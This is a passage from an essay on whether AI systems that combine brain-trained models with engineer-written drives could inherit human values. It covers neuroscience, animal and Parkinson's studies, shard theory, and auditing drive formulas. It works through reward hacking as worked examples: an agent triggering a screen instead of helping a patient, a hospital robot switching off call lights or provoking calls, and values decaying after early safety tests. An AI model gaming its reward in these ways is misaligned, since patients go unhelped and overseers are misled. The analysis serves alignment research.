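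The results on strangers are impressive given how few people the model was trained on. On the cleanest test data, from people watching films in a 7-tesla scanner, the model's predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The median volunteer's recording matched the group only about half as well, though a single person's scan contains a lot of noise, which gives the model an advantage. After fine-tuning on up to an hour of a new person's recordings, the model predicted that person's responses two to four times better than a simpler model trained only on those recordings. Accuracy also kept rising as the team added training hours, with no sign of levelling off.

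Still, a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the average response. The model also loses information about where things are in the picture, because the team averaged the video features over the whole picture to save memory. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out that the original tests left out some of the best-established facts about sensory cortex, such as its map of the visual field.

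The team also used TRIBE v2 to rerun classic experiments in simulation. The experiment most relevant to values compared sentences about emotional pain with sentences about physical pain. The model correctly predicted stronger activity for emotional pain in two regions, including the temporo-parietal junction, so it can distinguish the two kinds of pain well enough to predict a brain scan.

TRIBE v2 covers seven structures below the cortex (the hippocampus, amygdala, thalamus, caudate, putamen, pallidum and accumbens) as well as the lateral ventricles, which are fluid-filled cavities. Its accuracy there was two to three times lower than in the cortex. It omits the hypothalamus and brainstem, and most of the structures it covers belong to what Byrnes calls the learning subsystem. On his theory, the model therefore contains almost none of the machinery that generates motives.

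Preparing the data removes more. The team rescaled the signal at each point so that every session had the same average and spread. It also subtracted slow drifts, because a model can use them to raise its score misleadingly in regions that are otherwise hard to predict. But hunger, tiredness and mood also change slowly, so this can remove their effects too. In the made-up region whose activity is 3x + 2d, where x is the food in a picture and d is hunger, pictures with x = 1, 2 and 3 produce 5, 8 and 11 in a volunteer who has eaten (d = 1), and 9, 12 and 15 in a very hungry one (d = 3). After rescaling, both sets become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the effect of hunger is gone before training begins. Real data would keep some trace of hunger if it made food stand out more from everything else in the film, but would lose a general shift in someone's state.

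For a hybrid, though, the larger gap is that the model built by d'Ascoli and colleagues treats the brain as a "passive observer" and doesn't produce behaviour, a limitation they call fundamental.

### Speech models tuned on brain data

Toneva's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026) describes *brain-tuning*, in which researchers take a pretrained AI model and bring its internal representations closer to brain activity recorded during a natural task, such as listening to a story. The idea goes back at least to 2019, when researchers tuned the language model BERT on scans of people reading a chapter of a book. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024) extended it to three families of speech models and found that they became better at tasks involving meaning.

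Those speech models learned from one listener at a time. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) trained two small speech models, of 90 million parameters each, on recordings of three people who had each heard about 16 hours of podcast stories. For every stretch of audio, the model had to predict one listener's response, then the next listener's. This is close to what Gwern proposed in 2018. Moussa and Toneva also trained the model to predict the listeners' average response, but it did worse, possibly because averaging discards information that only one person's brain carries.

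They then tested the tuned models on people whose data had not been used in the tuning. The tuned models needed about a fifth as much fMRI data from a new person to match the original model's accuracy. Their match with brain activity in language regions improved by up to 50%, and they again did better on tasks involving meaning.

The last result matters most, because it is not very surprising that models trained on brain recordings get better at predicting brain activity. It shows that training on fMRI can improve a speech model in ways that are useful outside neuroscience, which fits the idea of a human prior. But these are small models trained on sound. A large language model already captures far more about meaning, so the same recordings might add little to it.

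Brain-tuning has continued to improve as a way to predict brain activity. *RABBiT* (2026) describes a brain-tuned speech model that outperformed TRIBE v2 at predicting activity in the visual areas of people who were only listening to stories. TRIBE v2 received a blank video input in that comparison. It was trained to handle missing inputs, but its designers built it mainly for sound, text and pictures together.

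### Decisions and robust vision

Gallo Aquino, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Brain2Model Transfer*, come closer to a system that acts. They recorded single neurons in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. The patients saw a sequence of images and said whether each one was the current target. Once they identified it correctly, a different image became the target, so they had to remember which image to look for. The researchers then trained a small artificial network on the same task, using the patients' brain activity as an extra training signal.

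The network learned by reducing a combined error,

L_total = (1 − α) L_task + α L_transfer

L_task is the network's error on the task, L_transfer measures how far its internal activity is from the brain's, and α sets the balance between them. One way to compute L_transfer is to check whether the network's response to an image resembles the brain's response to the same image more than its responses to other images. With three images, suppose the similarity score is 2 for the matching pair and 0 for the other two pairs. The error is then −log(e² / (e² + 1 + 1)), or about 0.24. If all three scores were equal, the error would be log 3, or about 1.10, so training to reduce the error pushes the network towards the first case.

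Networks trained with the brain as a teacher learned faster and predicted more accurately than networks trained without a teacher. The researchers report the same pattern for a different kind of network that reconstructed driving scenes. These comparisons don't show that a brain is a better teacher than, say, a larger AI model. Gallo Aquino and colleagues argue that brains are worth using because they form compact, abstract representations from far less data.

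The formula also shows that the result has little to do with inheriting goals. The researchers specified the task's target in L_task. The brain data affected how the network represented the images and how quickly it learned to do what L_task rewarded. If the researchers had rewarded it for always picking the wrong image, the patients' brain data might have helped it learn that too.

Vision researchers have tried to give AI the brain's robustness. Mineault and colleagues say a main reason to model AI on people is that people can cope with conditions far from anything they have experienced. Ordinary image-recognition networks lack this ability, and a change too small for a person to notice can make them mistake one object for another. Dapello and colleagues trained vision networks to match recordings from a high-level visual area in macaque monkeys, and the networks became harder to fool with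 such changes and more similar to human brains.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths have shown that training vision models to match people's judgements also makes the models more robust, and judgements are much cheaper to collect than brain recordings. It is still unclear how much robustness a model could gain from the brain in total, and any gain would improve the system's perception, not its aims.

### Moral judgements

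The attempt at moral fine-tuning that Mineault and colleagues mention is the most direct test so far of whether brain data can improve a model's ethics. It used older brain scans from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology of volunteers who read short scenarios about harmful, impure or neutral actions and rated how moral each one was on a four-point scale. The researchers reduced each scan to 1,024 numbers and trained four language models related to BERT to predict those numbers from the text of the scenario. They also trained the models on ETHICS, a collection of questions about everyday morality, and tested whether models trained on both did better on new ETHICS questions than models trained on ETHICS alone.

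After 450 training runs, the team found no consistent improvement in any of the four models. One model's score rose by 2.5% on the ordinary questions and 1% on the harder ones, but both gains were within the margin of error.

This null result is less informative than it looks, because fine-tuning did not improve how well the models' internal activity predicted the volunteers' scans. If the models learned nothing about moral judgement from the scans, the experiment couldn't have shown whether such information helps. It does show that the obvious approach fails with a small, noisy dataset and models of this size, but the researchers don't regard it as strong evidence that the idea is hopeless.

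They had also hoped to test whether the scans add anything to the ratings volunteers gave by pressing buttons, but didn't run that comparison. Even a positive result would have been about how well a model classifies actions, not how it acts.

### Learning values from human-like similarities

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) did test a system that chooses actions, but they used no brain recordings. They measured how people represent actions by asking them how similar pairs of actions seemed, and they asked language models the same question. An artificial agent then received one fixed table of similarities and had to learn human values by trial and error.

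In each of 1,000 rounds, the agent saw 10 actions drawn at random from a set of 50 and picked one. Its reward was the score people had given that action, plus random noise. The researchers tracked the average score and counted how often the agent picked an action people had rated as bad. They repeated this for ten values, including honesty and fairness.

The more closely an agent's similarities agreed with people's, the faster it learned and the fewer bad actions it took along the way. It also judged new actions better. A simplified case from the paper's theory shows why. Suppose the agent has already tried two actions, with rewards y₀ and y₁. Its prediction for a new action is

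ŷ = c_g (y₀ + y₁) / (σ² + c_p)

where c_g is the similarity between the new action and each old one, c_p is the similarity between the two old ones, and σ² is the similarity of any action to itself. Let the old actions be stealing sweets and stealing a wallet, each with a score of −10, and the new one be stealing a bicycle. Set σ² to 1 and c_p to 0.6. An agent that sees bicycle theft as much like the others, with c_g = 0.8, predicts 0.8 × (−20) / 1.6 = −10, and will avoid it. An agent with c_g = 0.2 predicts only −2.5 and is more likely to try it. Wynn and colleagues also show that errors in c_g do more damage than errors of the same size in c_p.

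This is good evidence that a human prior can make learning safer. Engineers can't list every harmful act in advance, and an agent that generalises from penalties the way people do needs to make fewer harmful mistakes to learn what to avoid. If brain recordings made a model's similarity judgments more human-like than text alone does, a hybrid could have the same advantage. Wynn and colleagues say human-like representations are helpful but not sufficient for acceptable values.

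The formula shows why they are not sufficient. If someone rewards theft, so that both old scores are +10, the agent with human-like similarities predicts +10 for the bicycle, and the other agent predicts +2.5. The more human-like agent is now more inclined to steal, because its representations let it quickly learn whatever values the reward function contains.

### Do these models explain the brain?

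Anyone who wants to attach drives to a cortical predictor will have to find concepts such as cruelty inside it, which will be easier if people can understand how these models are organised. Neuroscientists disagree about whether they can. On 11 November 2026, The Journal of Neuroscience published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault, lead author of *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether a model that predicts brain activity well will help explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

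One reason for doubt is that a model can predict well without providing understanding. Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick address this gap in *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025), and Pavlick told The Brown Daily Herald, in *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026), "You can't explain one black box with another black box." The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* suggests that the problem may be permanent. A classic theory, such as the four-variable model of how a neuron fires, is small enough for a person to work through in their head. An AI model doesn't need to be that compact, so people may never be able to understand an accurate one.

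Among the new results, a study of bats best shows that a predictive model can lead people to a fact about the brain that they had missed, as long as they can check it against real neurons. Lowet, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *A hippocampal digital Twin reveals latent structure in freely flying bats*, trained a network on the bats' hippocampal activity and flight paths, and it predicted both accurately. They found that the network represented different routes between the same two places in a similar way, even where the routes were far apart. They then went back to the recordings and found that the bats' neurons fired at corresponding stages of the different routes, in much the same order.

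The bat study is also relevant to the argument about bodies. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that brains evolved together with bodies, and that models that leave this out will misrepresent what brains do. Two years before the debate, Mineault had himself proposed giving digital twins a simulated body. This is a practical problem for a hybrid, because someone lying still in a scanner can't run away or help anyone up, so much of the brain activity that links a motive to an action never occurs. Lowet and colleagues recorded bats that chose where to fly, and their model learned from those choices.

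### A test of what a system pursues

None of these experiments measured whether training on brain recordings changes the goals of a system that acts. Wynn and colleagues used a system that acts but no brain recordings, and Brain2Model Transfer gave the network its goal and measured how well the network learned it. An experiment that measures this change looks feasible with existing methods.

Researchers would start with many copies of one pretrained model that can act in a simulated world. They would collect brain recordings from people making choices that affect others, such as dividing real money with a stranger, since films are a poor source of such decisions. The Stanford Digital Brain Project's planned recordings of decision-making might supply some of the data. The researchers would then split the copies into four groups and tune each group differently.

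| Group | Tuned on | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | The situations and what people chose | Shows what behaviour alone can teach |
| Real recordings | The same, plus each person's brain activity | The treatment under test |
| Shuffled recordings | The same, plus brain activity from the wrong situations | Checks whether any noisy extra target has the same effect |
| Language-model targets | The same, plus the internal activity of a larger language model | Checks whether a cheaper teacher does as well |

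Moussa and Toneva already use a language model's activity as a comparison in their speech work, so that part of the design isn't new. The researchers would first have to confirm that the group with real recordings predicts unseen brain activity better than the others. The moral fine-tuning study failed at this step.

All four groups would then learn the same job with the same reward. Suppose they deliver medicine in a simulated hospital and earn a point for each successful delivery. During training, a screen records a delivery exactly when the patient gets the medicine, so the reward fits the goal of helping the patient and the goal of triggering the screen equally well. In the test, the researchers stop all learning and separate the two. In some cases the screen is broken and only the patient benefits, and in others the agent can trigger the screen without delivering anything. The main measurement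 is how often each agent acts for the patient's sake. If real recordings raise that figure above those of all three comparison groups, they have changed what the system pursues in a way that people's choices and a cheaper teacher did not.

The experiment would need many separately trained agents, because two agents with identical training can end up with different goals by chance. Suppose the share of choices that favour the patient typically varies by 10 percentage points between such agents. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between the groups at the usual 5% threshold, the researchers would need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10/10)² ≈ 16 agents per group. To detect a difference of 5 points, they would need about 63 per group.

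A higher score could still come from a human prior, since an agent with human-like concepts might find "help the patient" easier to learn. To distinguish this from inherited values, the researchers could train fresh copies from each group with a harmful reward, such as a point for every patient who goes without medicine. An agent with only a human prior should learn the harmful behavior faster than the others, as the agent with human-like similarities did in the theft example. An agent that has inherited some concern for people should learn it more slowly, or drop it sooner once the reward stops.

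## Do learned human values survive a change of drives?

A hybrid would attach knowledge that people learned under human drives to drives that engineers wrote. No biologist has tested the equivalent in an adult animal by giving it a different hypothalamus and brainstem. But hormones, drugs, mutations and injuries alter parts of the motivational system while sparing most of what an animal or person has learned. In these cases, some values change as soon as a drive changes, and others last until experience gradually weakens them.

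### A cue that rats had learned to avoid

The clearest example of an immediate change is an experiment on 12 rats, which Robinson and Berridge (2013) describe in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. A metal lever slid into the cage, and then water about three times as salty as the sea flowed into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. The rats found it disgusting. A second lever preceded sugar water, and a third preceded nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

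The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that overnight put them into a state of salt deficiency they had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it and grasped, sniffed and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They had not yet tasted salt in their new state, so they could not have learned that it had become pleasant. When they tasted it later that day, they showed about 40 times as many signs of enjoyment, such as licking their paws, as on any earlier day. Days later, with their salt levels back to normal, the rats partly returned to avoiding the lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

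The rats had kept a piece of knowledge, that this lever means saltiness. Its value to them depended on the state of their bodies when they met the lever again. Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. For this case it amounts to

pull of the cue = r + log κ + γV(s′)

Here r is the reward the animal has learned to expect from the cue, and γV(s′) is the discounted value of whatever follows, as in the formula for reward-prediction error. The new term, κ, represents the current state of body and brain. In the state in which the animal learned, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. Suppose r is −2 for the salt lever and nothing follows. If salt deficiency raises κ to 55, log κ is about 4, and the lever's value rises to about +2 without any new experience. Multiplying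 r by κ instead would give −110, making the lever even more repellent.

κ can't be a general boost, however. If it were, the lever that predicted nothing would also have gained 4, and the rats went on ignoring it. Something must connect the body's need for salt to this lever in particular. The Thought Assessors in Byrnes's theory could do so. One assessor would learn to predict a salty taste, and the steering subsystem would treat that prediction as good or bad news depending on how much salt the body had.

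Dopamine neurons show the same reversal. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that their activity fell below its usual level when rats that had enough salt tasted it. After the rats were depleted of salt, the taste raised that activity higher than sugar had. The paper also suggests that salt may be the only food that can act as either a punishment or a reward depending on the body's state, so other learned values may not reverse so completely.

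Engineers could probably write a drive of this kind. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) describes a learning agent with an explicit drive function, which measures how far the body is from its ideal state. The function lets the agent reproduce how taste and need combine in salt appetite. Connecting such a drive to a cortical predictor would be harder. Rats are born with a salt drive and the wiring that links it to taste, even if they never need the drive. A hybrid's engineers would have to build that link themselves, and if every volunteer had eaten before the scan, the predictor might not even have an input for hunger.

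Even in rats, a change of drive immediately alters responses to cues more reliably than it alters planned actions. Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier experiments in which salt-deficient rats would not perform an action that had previously produced salt until they had tasted salt in the new state. In another experiment, salt-deficient rats immediately pressed a lever more if it had always been paired with salt, but that lever was also a cue. A change of drive can therefore affect some behaviour at once and leave other behaviour unchanged until the animal has new experience.

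### Patients who take dopamine drugs

Doctors sometimes change people's motives by accident when they treat Parkinson's disease. The disease kills dopamine neurons, and many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors. Some then develop impulse-control disorders and gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively.

Weintraub, Koester and Potenza (2010), in *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, assessed 3,090 patients, using raters who didn't know which drugs each patient took. MDedge's *Parkinson's Tx May Raise Risk of Impulse Control* gives the results as the team first presented them at a conference. When assessed, 17% of patients on agonists had at least one disorder, compared with 7% of the others. Compulsive buying affected 7.2% and 2.9%, and pathological gambling 3.5% and 1.6%. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and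 Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder in the Luxembourg Parkinson Cohort*, found nearly the same difference in a smaller group.

Those studies counted the patients who had a disorder at a single point in time. Corvol and colleagues followed 306 patients who had no disorder at the start and interviewed them every year for up to five years (*Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, 2018).

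| Study | What it counted | With agonists | Without agonists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weintraub and colleagues | Patients with a current disorder | 17% | 7% |
| Binck and colleagues | Patients with current symptoms | 15.4% | 6.9% |
| Corvol and colleagues | Patients who developed a disorder within five years | 51.5% | 12.4% |

The 12.4% is uncertain (95% confidence interval 4.8% to 30%) because few patients in that study had never taken an agonist. All these figures may also be too low, since patients often hide the problem. Wolfschlag, Ståhl and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical aspects of impulsive-compulsive behaviors under dopaminergic treatment*, mention a Swiss study in which relatives reported compulsive sexuality in 55% of patients, while only 17% of patients reported it themselves. In the 349 studies they reviewed, most estimates of the share of patients with some compulsive behaviour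 fall between 15% and 35%.

The evidence points to the drugs, rather than Parkinson's disease itself, as the cause. In the Luxembourg cohort, patients who took no agonists had about the same rate of disorders as healthy people, according to the conference abstract *Frequency of impulse control disorder in Parkinson's*. Corvol and colleagues found that the risk rose with the dose and length of treatment, and that the disorders gradually went away after patients stopped the drugs.

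*A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders* (Bilbao, Serralunga and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of people without Parkinson's who took such drugs for benign pituitary tumours. The odds of a disorder were 2.39 times as high in people who took the drugs as in people who didn't. The association was clear for compulsive sexuality but not for gambling. The reviewers judged every study to be at serious risk of confounding, so the exact figure is unreliable, though it agrees with the Parkinson's results.

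A man who has been careful with money for sixty years can therefore start gambling because of a pill, and quit some time after he stops taking it. He still knows what money is for, but the drug has changed how strongly a possible win attracts him, and perhaps how well he can resist it, since Bilbao and colleagues think agonists also weaken inhibition.

The same figures offer some support for inheritance. At any one time, about five in six patients on agonists have no impulse-control disorder, so most people's learned values withstand the drug, at least for a while. But about half of those who took agonists developed a disorder within five years, so examining these patients only once would make their values seem more stable than they were.

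A hybrid would undergo a much larger change than patients on agonists, who keep their hypothalamus, their affection for their families and their fear of debt while one chemical system works abnormally. A hybrid would have none of its volunteers' original drives. But an agonist acts on receptors that are already connected to everything a person has learned, whereas a hybrid's new drive modules, if badly connected, might have little effect on the learned part.

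### Mice without dopamine

Zhou and Palmiter (1995), in *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*, went further and altered the genes of mice so that their dopamine neurons could not make dopamine. The mice seemed healthy at birth but stopped feeding within a few weeks, and without treatment such mice starve even with food in the cage. Their dopamine neurons and connections looked normal. Within minutes of an injection of L-DOPA, which the body converts into dopamine, the mice moved and ate more than ordinary mice.

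Feeding can be restored with only about 10% of the normal dopamine level in the striatum, according to *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes*. With L-DOPA, the mice can also learn to press the correct lever for food as well as normal mice do (Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues, 2006, *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum*).

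Poor control of movement may cause some of the starvation in the untreated mice. In *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice*, Fujita, Hagino and colleagues (2017) filmed adult mice that regular L-DOPA injections had kept alive. Three days after the last injection, the mice still went to a soft gel food about as often as normal mice and spent about as long eating it, but they swallowed less. Such mice also have trouble with hard pellets. Fujita and colleagues conclude that the mice had not lost their motivation to eat.

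The adults in that experiment had also been treated for months, which gave them time to learn to eat. Their persistence may partly be a habit that formed while dopamine was available, although the experiment didn't test this.

Losing dopamine is more like disabling the drives than replacing them, and it also impairs movement. For a hybrid, the mouse results mainly suggest that even a well-formed learned part may do very little without suitable signals from the rest of the system. If the drive modules worked badly, the hybrid might be inert rather than kind or cruel.

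### Habits that outlast their reward

Other experiments show that learned behaviour can continue after its reward has lost its value. Christopher Adams, in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982), trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. He then made the pellets repulsive by pairing them with a drug that caused nausea. In a test without pellets, rats that had made only 100 rewarded presses pressed less, but rats that had made 500 did not. After enough practice, the action apparently no longer depended on whether the rat wanted the pellets.

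This is harder to show in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to create such habits in volunteers through extra training. But laboratory training is very short compared with a lifetime, and most people know someone who still switches off every light decades after they stopped worrying about the bill. Still, the best experimental evidence comes from animals and from simple actions such as pressing a lever, which is not much like keeping a promise.

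Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) makes a more ambitious claim about persistence, starting from assumptions much like Byrnes's. When a toddler drinks some juice by chance, the reward strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to it. After many repetitions the toddler has a "shard", a learned circuit that becomes active when juice might be available and steers the toddler towards plans for getting it. Other rewards build shards concerned with friends, status or honesty, and an adult's values are the whole collection of shards. In this account, reward formed the shards, but the adult is not pursuing reward.

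Most adults believe that heroin would feel extremely good, but they avoid it anyway. If they simply wanted the largest reward signal, they would take it. According to shard theory, they refuse because a life of addiction conflicts with the values they have now. By refusing, they also avoid the experience that would give them new values.

If an adult's concern for other people is a circuit in the cortex and nearby learning regions, a sufficiently good model of those regions might contain it. New drives would then change the concern only through further learning, and the system might even avoid experiences likely to weaken it. This is probably the best argument that a hybrid could inherit human values.

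Shard theory is mostly an argument from everyday experience and from how reinforcement learning works, and it has had little direct testing. The salt experiment shows that the theory is incomplete, because the rats' response reversed before any reward could retrain them. A defender could reply that salt appetite is an ancient bodily need and that honesty is different. Byrnes's view differs from shard theory on whether an adult value needs continuing support from the drives. He thinks that the steering subsystem keeps evaluating a person's thoughts throughout life. If he is right, a copy of the learned circuits without that evaluation might contain the concept of a friend and much knowledge about friendship, but no warmth toward friends.

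Anyone who argues that the hybrid inherits human values would also have to explain how shard theory applies to it, because shards are circuits that influence action and a cortical predictor only has to reproduce measurements of those circuits.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Brain injuries can stop moral knowledge from guiding behaviour. In *Impairment of Social and Moral Behavior Related to Early Damage in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (1999), Anderson, Bechara and colleagues compared two young adults who had damaged the front of the cortex before they were 16 months old with patients who had suffered similar damage as adults.

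Both groups made poor decisions in everyday life and gave little weight to future consequences. The patients injured as adults could still describe social rules and reason sensibly about moral problems, though this knowledge did little to guide their behavior. The two patients injured in infancy reasoned about moral dilemmas as young children do, mainly in terms of avoiding punishment. They lied and stole, and showed little guilt. A plausible explanation is that the damaged region helps to connect thoughts about an action with feelings about its results. Much of a person's social and moral knowledge may never form without that connection, but knowledge that has already formed remains if the connection is lost in adulthood.

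The adult cases resemble a hybrid in that the volunteers' drives and feelings were working normally while they learned about right and wrong. A model of their cortex could therefore contain an adult's moral knowledge. The hybrid's engineers would then separate that knowledge from the emotional system that led the volunteers to act on it. The resulting machine could give excellent answers to ethical questions but ignore them when it acts.

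These patients are only a partial comparison, because they lost cortex and kept their hypothalamus and brainstem, whereas a hybrid would keep a model of the cortex and lose the rest. Two people are also a very small sample for conclusions about moral development. The adult cases are better evidence for the narrower point that moral knowledge can survive after it stops governing behaviour.

### Small errors in brain chemistry

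Even a small change of drives can matter. The 2026 memo that estimated the hourly cost of an emulation distinguishes between how neurons respond from moment to moment and the slower rules by which experience changes them. The moment-to-moment responses seem fairly robust, since people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, but the slower rules seem much more sensitive to chemistry. Common antidepressants alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines make it harder to form memories, and poor sleep interferes with storing them.

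The memo concludes that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would probably still be coherent. It would resemble someone who had taken a drug for a long time, recognisably the same person but with altered learning, emotions and personality. The memo's drug examples are much stronger than its weakest example, a common variant of the COMT gene, whose enzyme breaks down dopamine. According to the memo, the variant has a measurable effect on cognitive style, but a 2008 meta-analysis by Barnett, Scoriels and Munafò found little if any effect on cognition.

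A hybrid's engineers would write the part that stands in for neuromodulators, so they would choose these rules, largely by guesswork at present. A small mistake might go unnoticed in conversation and show up only in what the system came to care about after months of learning.

### What would change first

How much a hybrid keeps from its volunteers depends on how it chooses its actions. If the drive modules alone decide, the system would judge everything by its new drives from the start and keep only the volunteers' knowledge and concepts. If the learned part also proposes actions, as it would in an embodied digital twin, the hybrid could start with human habits as well. The evidence suggests that a hybrid with such habits would change in roughly the following order.

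| What the learned part contains | Likely effect of new drives | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations of things that a drive scores directly, such as food or pain | New value at once, if the drive is connected to the right concept | The salt lever |
| Plans for getting those things | New value after the system has experienced the results | Rats that had to taste salt before they would work for it |
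| Well-practised habits, and perhaps commitments | No change at first, then gradual change if the system keeps learning | Rats that kept pressing for repulsive pellets |
| Knowledge of moral rules | Little change, but possibly less influence on behaviour | Patients with brain damage in adulthood |

Concern for other people is the hardest value to classify. If it works like salt appetite, where a drive has to give weight to a learned concept each time, it could disappear on the first day after the drives change. If it works as shard theory suggests, it could last for years. It may well work in both ways, because people often keep looking after a sick relative out of commitment on days when they feel no affection.

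A small calculation shows how gradual change might look from outside. Suppose a hybrid starts with a learned value of 10 for keeping a promise, and breaking it would bring a gain that the system values at 4. The new drives give a kept promise a score of 0. Each time the system keeps one, its learned value moves a tenth of the way towards that score, so after n promises the value is

V = 10 × 0.9ⁿ

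V is 4.3 after eight promises and 3.9 after nine. The system keeps its first nine promises and breaks the tenth, although nobody has changed anything since the engineers switched it on.

If a drive module instead gives a kept promise a score of 5, the value falls towards 5 and never goes below it, so the system keeps its promises. Stopping all learning after the swap would also preserve the value, but the system couldn't adapt. Otherwise, inherited values would give the engineers some time, but the drives would eventually have to support any behaviour the engineers wanted to keep. Safety tests in a hybrid's first weeks could easily miss a later change in behaviour, because they would partly measure habits that the new drives had not yet changed.

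## Does writing out the drives make a system easier to audit?

A hybrid's new drives would eventually determine which of its inherited habits survive, so anyone relying on it needs to know what those drives reward. Supporters of hybrids see it as an advantage that engineers write the drives as code, which people can read.

They are right about the code itself. An auditor can read a page of code and see which measurements it uses. The auditor can also enter any situation, including one too rare or dangerous to stage, and get the score at once. Version-control software records who changed which line and when. Engineers can alter a line without retraining the cortical predictor, because the drives played no part in its training. A neural network also accepts any input, but nobody can read its parameters and work out what it will do with an input they haven't tried. Even Byrnes, who is sceptical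 of most plans for brain-like AGI, thinks that programmers who write the steering code themselves keep complete control over how it works and can watch what it does as it runs.

### An audit of three drives

A formula from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, is simple enough to show what an audit can establish. They wanted to explain how an animal's bodily needs shape what it learns, and the salt-appetite model with an explicit drive function builds on the same theory. Each bodily variable, such as glucose or temperature, has a set point, which is its ideal level. The drive D measures how far the body is from all its set points together:

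D(H) = ( |h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

H is the list of current levels h₁, h₂ and so on, the starred values are the set points, and n and m control the shape of the function. When both are 2, D is ordinary straight-line distance. If an outcome changes the levels by K, the reward is the fall in D:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Food therefore rewards a hungry animal, and the same food punishes one that has already eaten too much.

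Suppose engineers use this formula, with n = m = 2, for a hospital robot. The robot has three drives, which are to keep its battery full, its motors at 40°C and the number of patients calling for help at zero. The engineers measure the battery gap in tenths of a full charge, the temperature gap in degrees and the third gap in calls. The gaps are now 2, 3 and 6. Answering all six calls would use two tenths of the battery.

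| | Battery gap | Temperature gap | Calls waiting | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7.00 | |
| After answering the calls | 4 | 3 | 0 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| After recharging | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6.71 | 0.29 |
| After cooling down | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6.32 | 0.68 |

Answering the calls scores best, and an auditor can confirm every number with a pocket calculator. It is more useful to check states that nobody has tried yet. With the battery at half charge, the gaps are 5, 3 and 6, and D is 8.37. Answering the calls then scores 0.75 and recharging scores 1.66, so the robot would recharge while six patients wait.

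The auditor can also calculate exactly when the robot's priorities switch. With six calls waiting and a battery gap of b, answering the calls leaves D² = (b + 2)² + 9, and recharging leaves D² = 9 + 36. Answering leaves the smaller D² only when b is less than 4, so the robot puts the patients before recharging only if its battery is more than 60% full.

Different numbers would move the switching point, but the tendency comes from the formula. Keramati and Gutkin designed it so that one unmet need lowers the reward for satisfying another, as hunger suppresses sexual behaviour in animals. Engineers who copied this feature would get a robot that becomes less helpful as its battery runs down. They could fix the problem in this example by counting each call twice, which changes one number and leaves the predictor as it is. The calls gap becomes 12, and the robot answers whenever b + 2 is less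 than 12, which is true whenever the battery has enough charge for the trip.

The formula also rules out one common way of cheating. If the engineers had given the robot a point for each call it answered, it could have earned more by provoking calls, perhaps by moving patients' water out of reach. Keramati and Gutkin prove that when an agent discounts future rewards, the behaviour that earns the most reward also minimises total discounted deviation from the set points. Suppose the robot's battery and temperature are ideal and it provokes six calls. It loses 6 immediately. Answering the calls one step later gets back at most 6, which a discount of 0.9 reduces to 5.4, so the robot loses at least 0.6 overall.

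The robot could still cheat by switching off the call system, because it detects call lights and not whether patients got help. This would leave gaps of 2, 3 and 0 and earn 3.39, compared with 2 for going to the patients. Animals have the same weakness in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, in which they compute reward from the taste of food, before their bodies have absorbed anything. This would explain why animals like saccharin, which has no calories, and why thirsty animals in one experiment learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. An auditor who asks where the robot's third number comes from can notice the weakness before the robot does, and keep the robot away from the switch.

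### LeCun's fixed cost module

Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes an AI design built around explicit drives. According to Meta's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a cost module produces a single number for the agent's discomfort. One part, the *intrinsic cost*, is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a breach of a coded rule. The other, the *critic*, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The agent plans with a learned world model and chooses the actions with the lowest expected cost, so a low cost plays the same role as a high reward.

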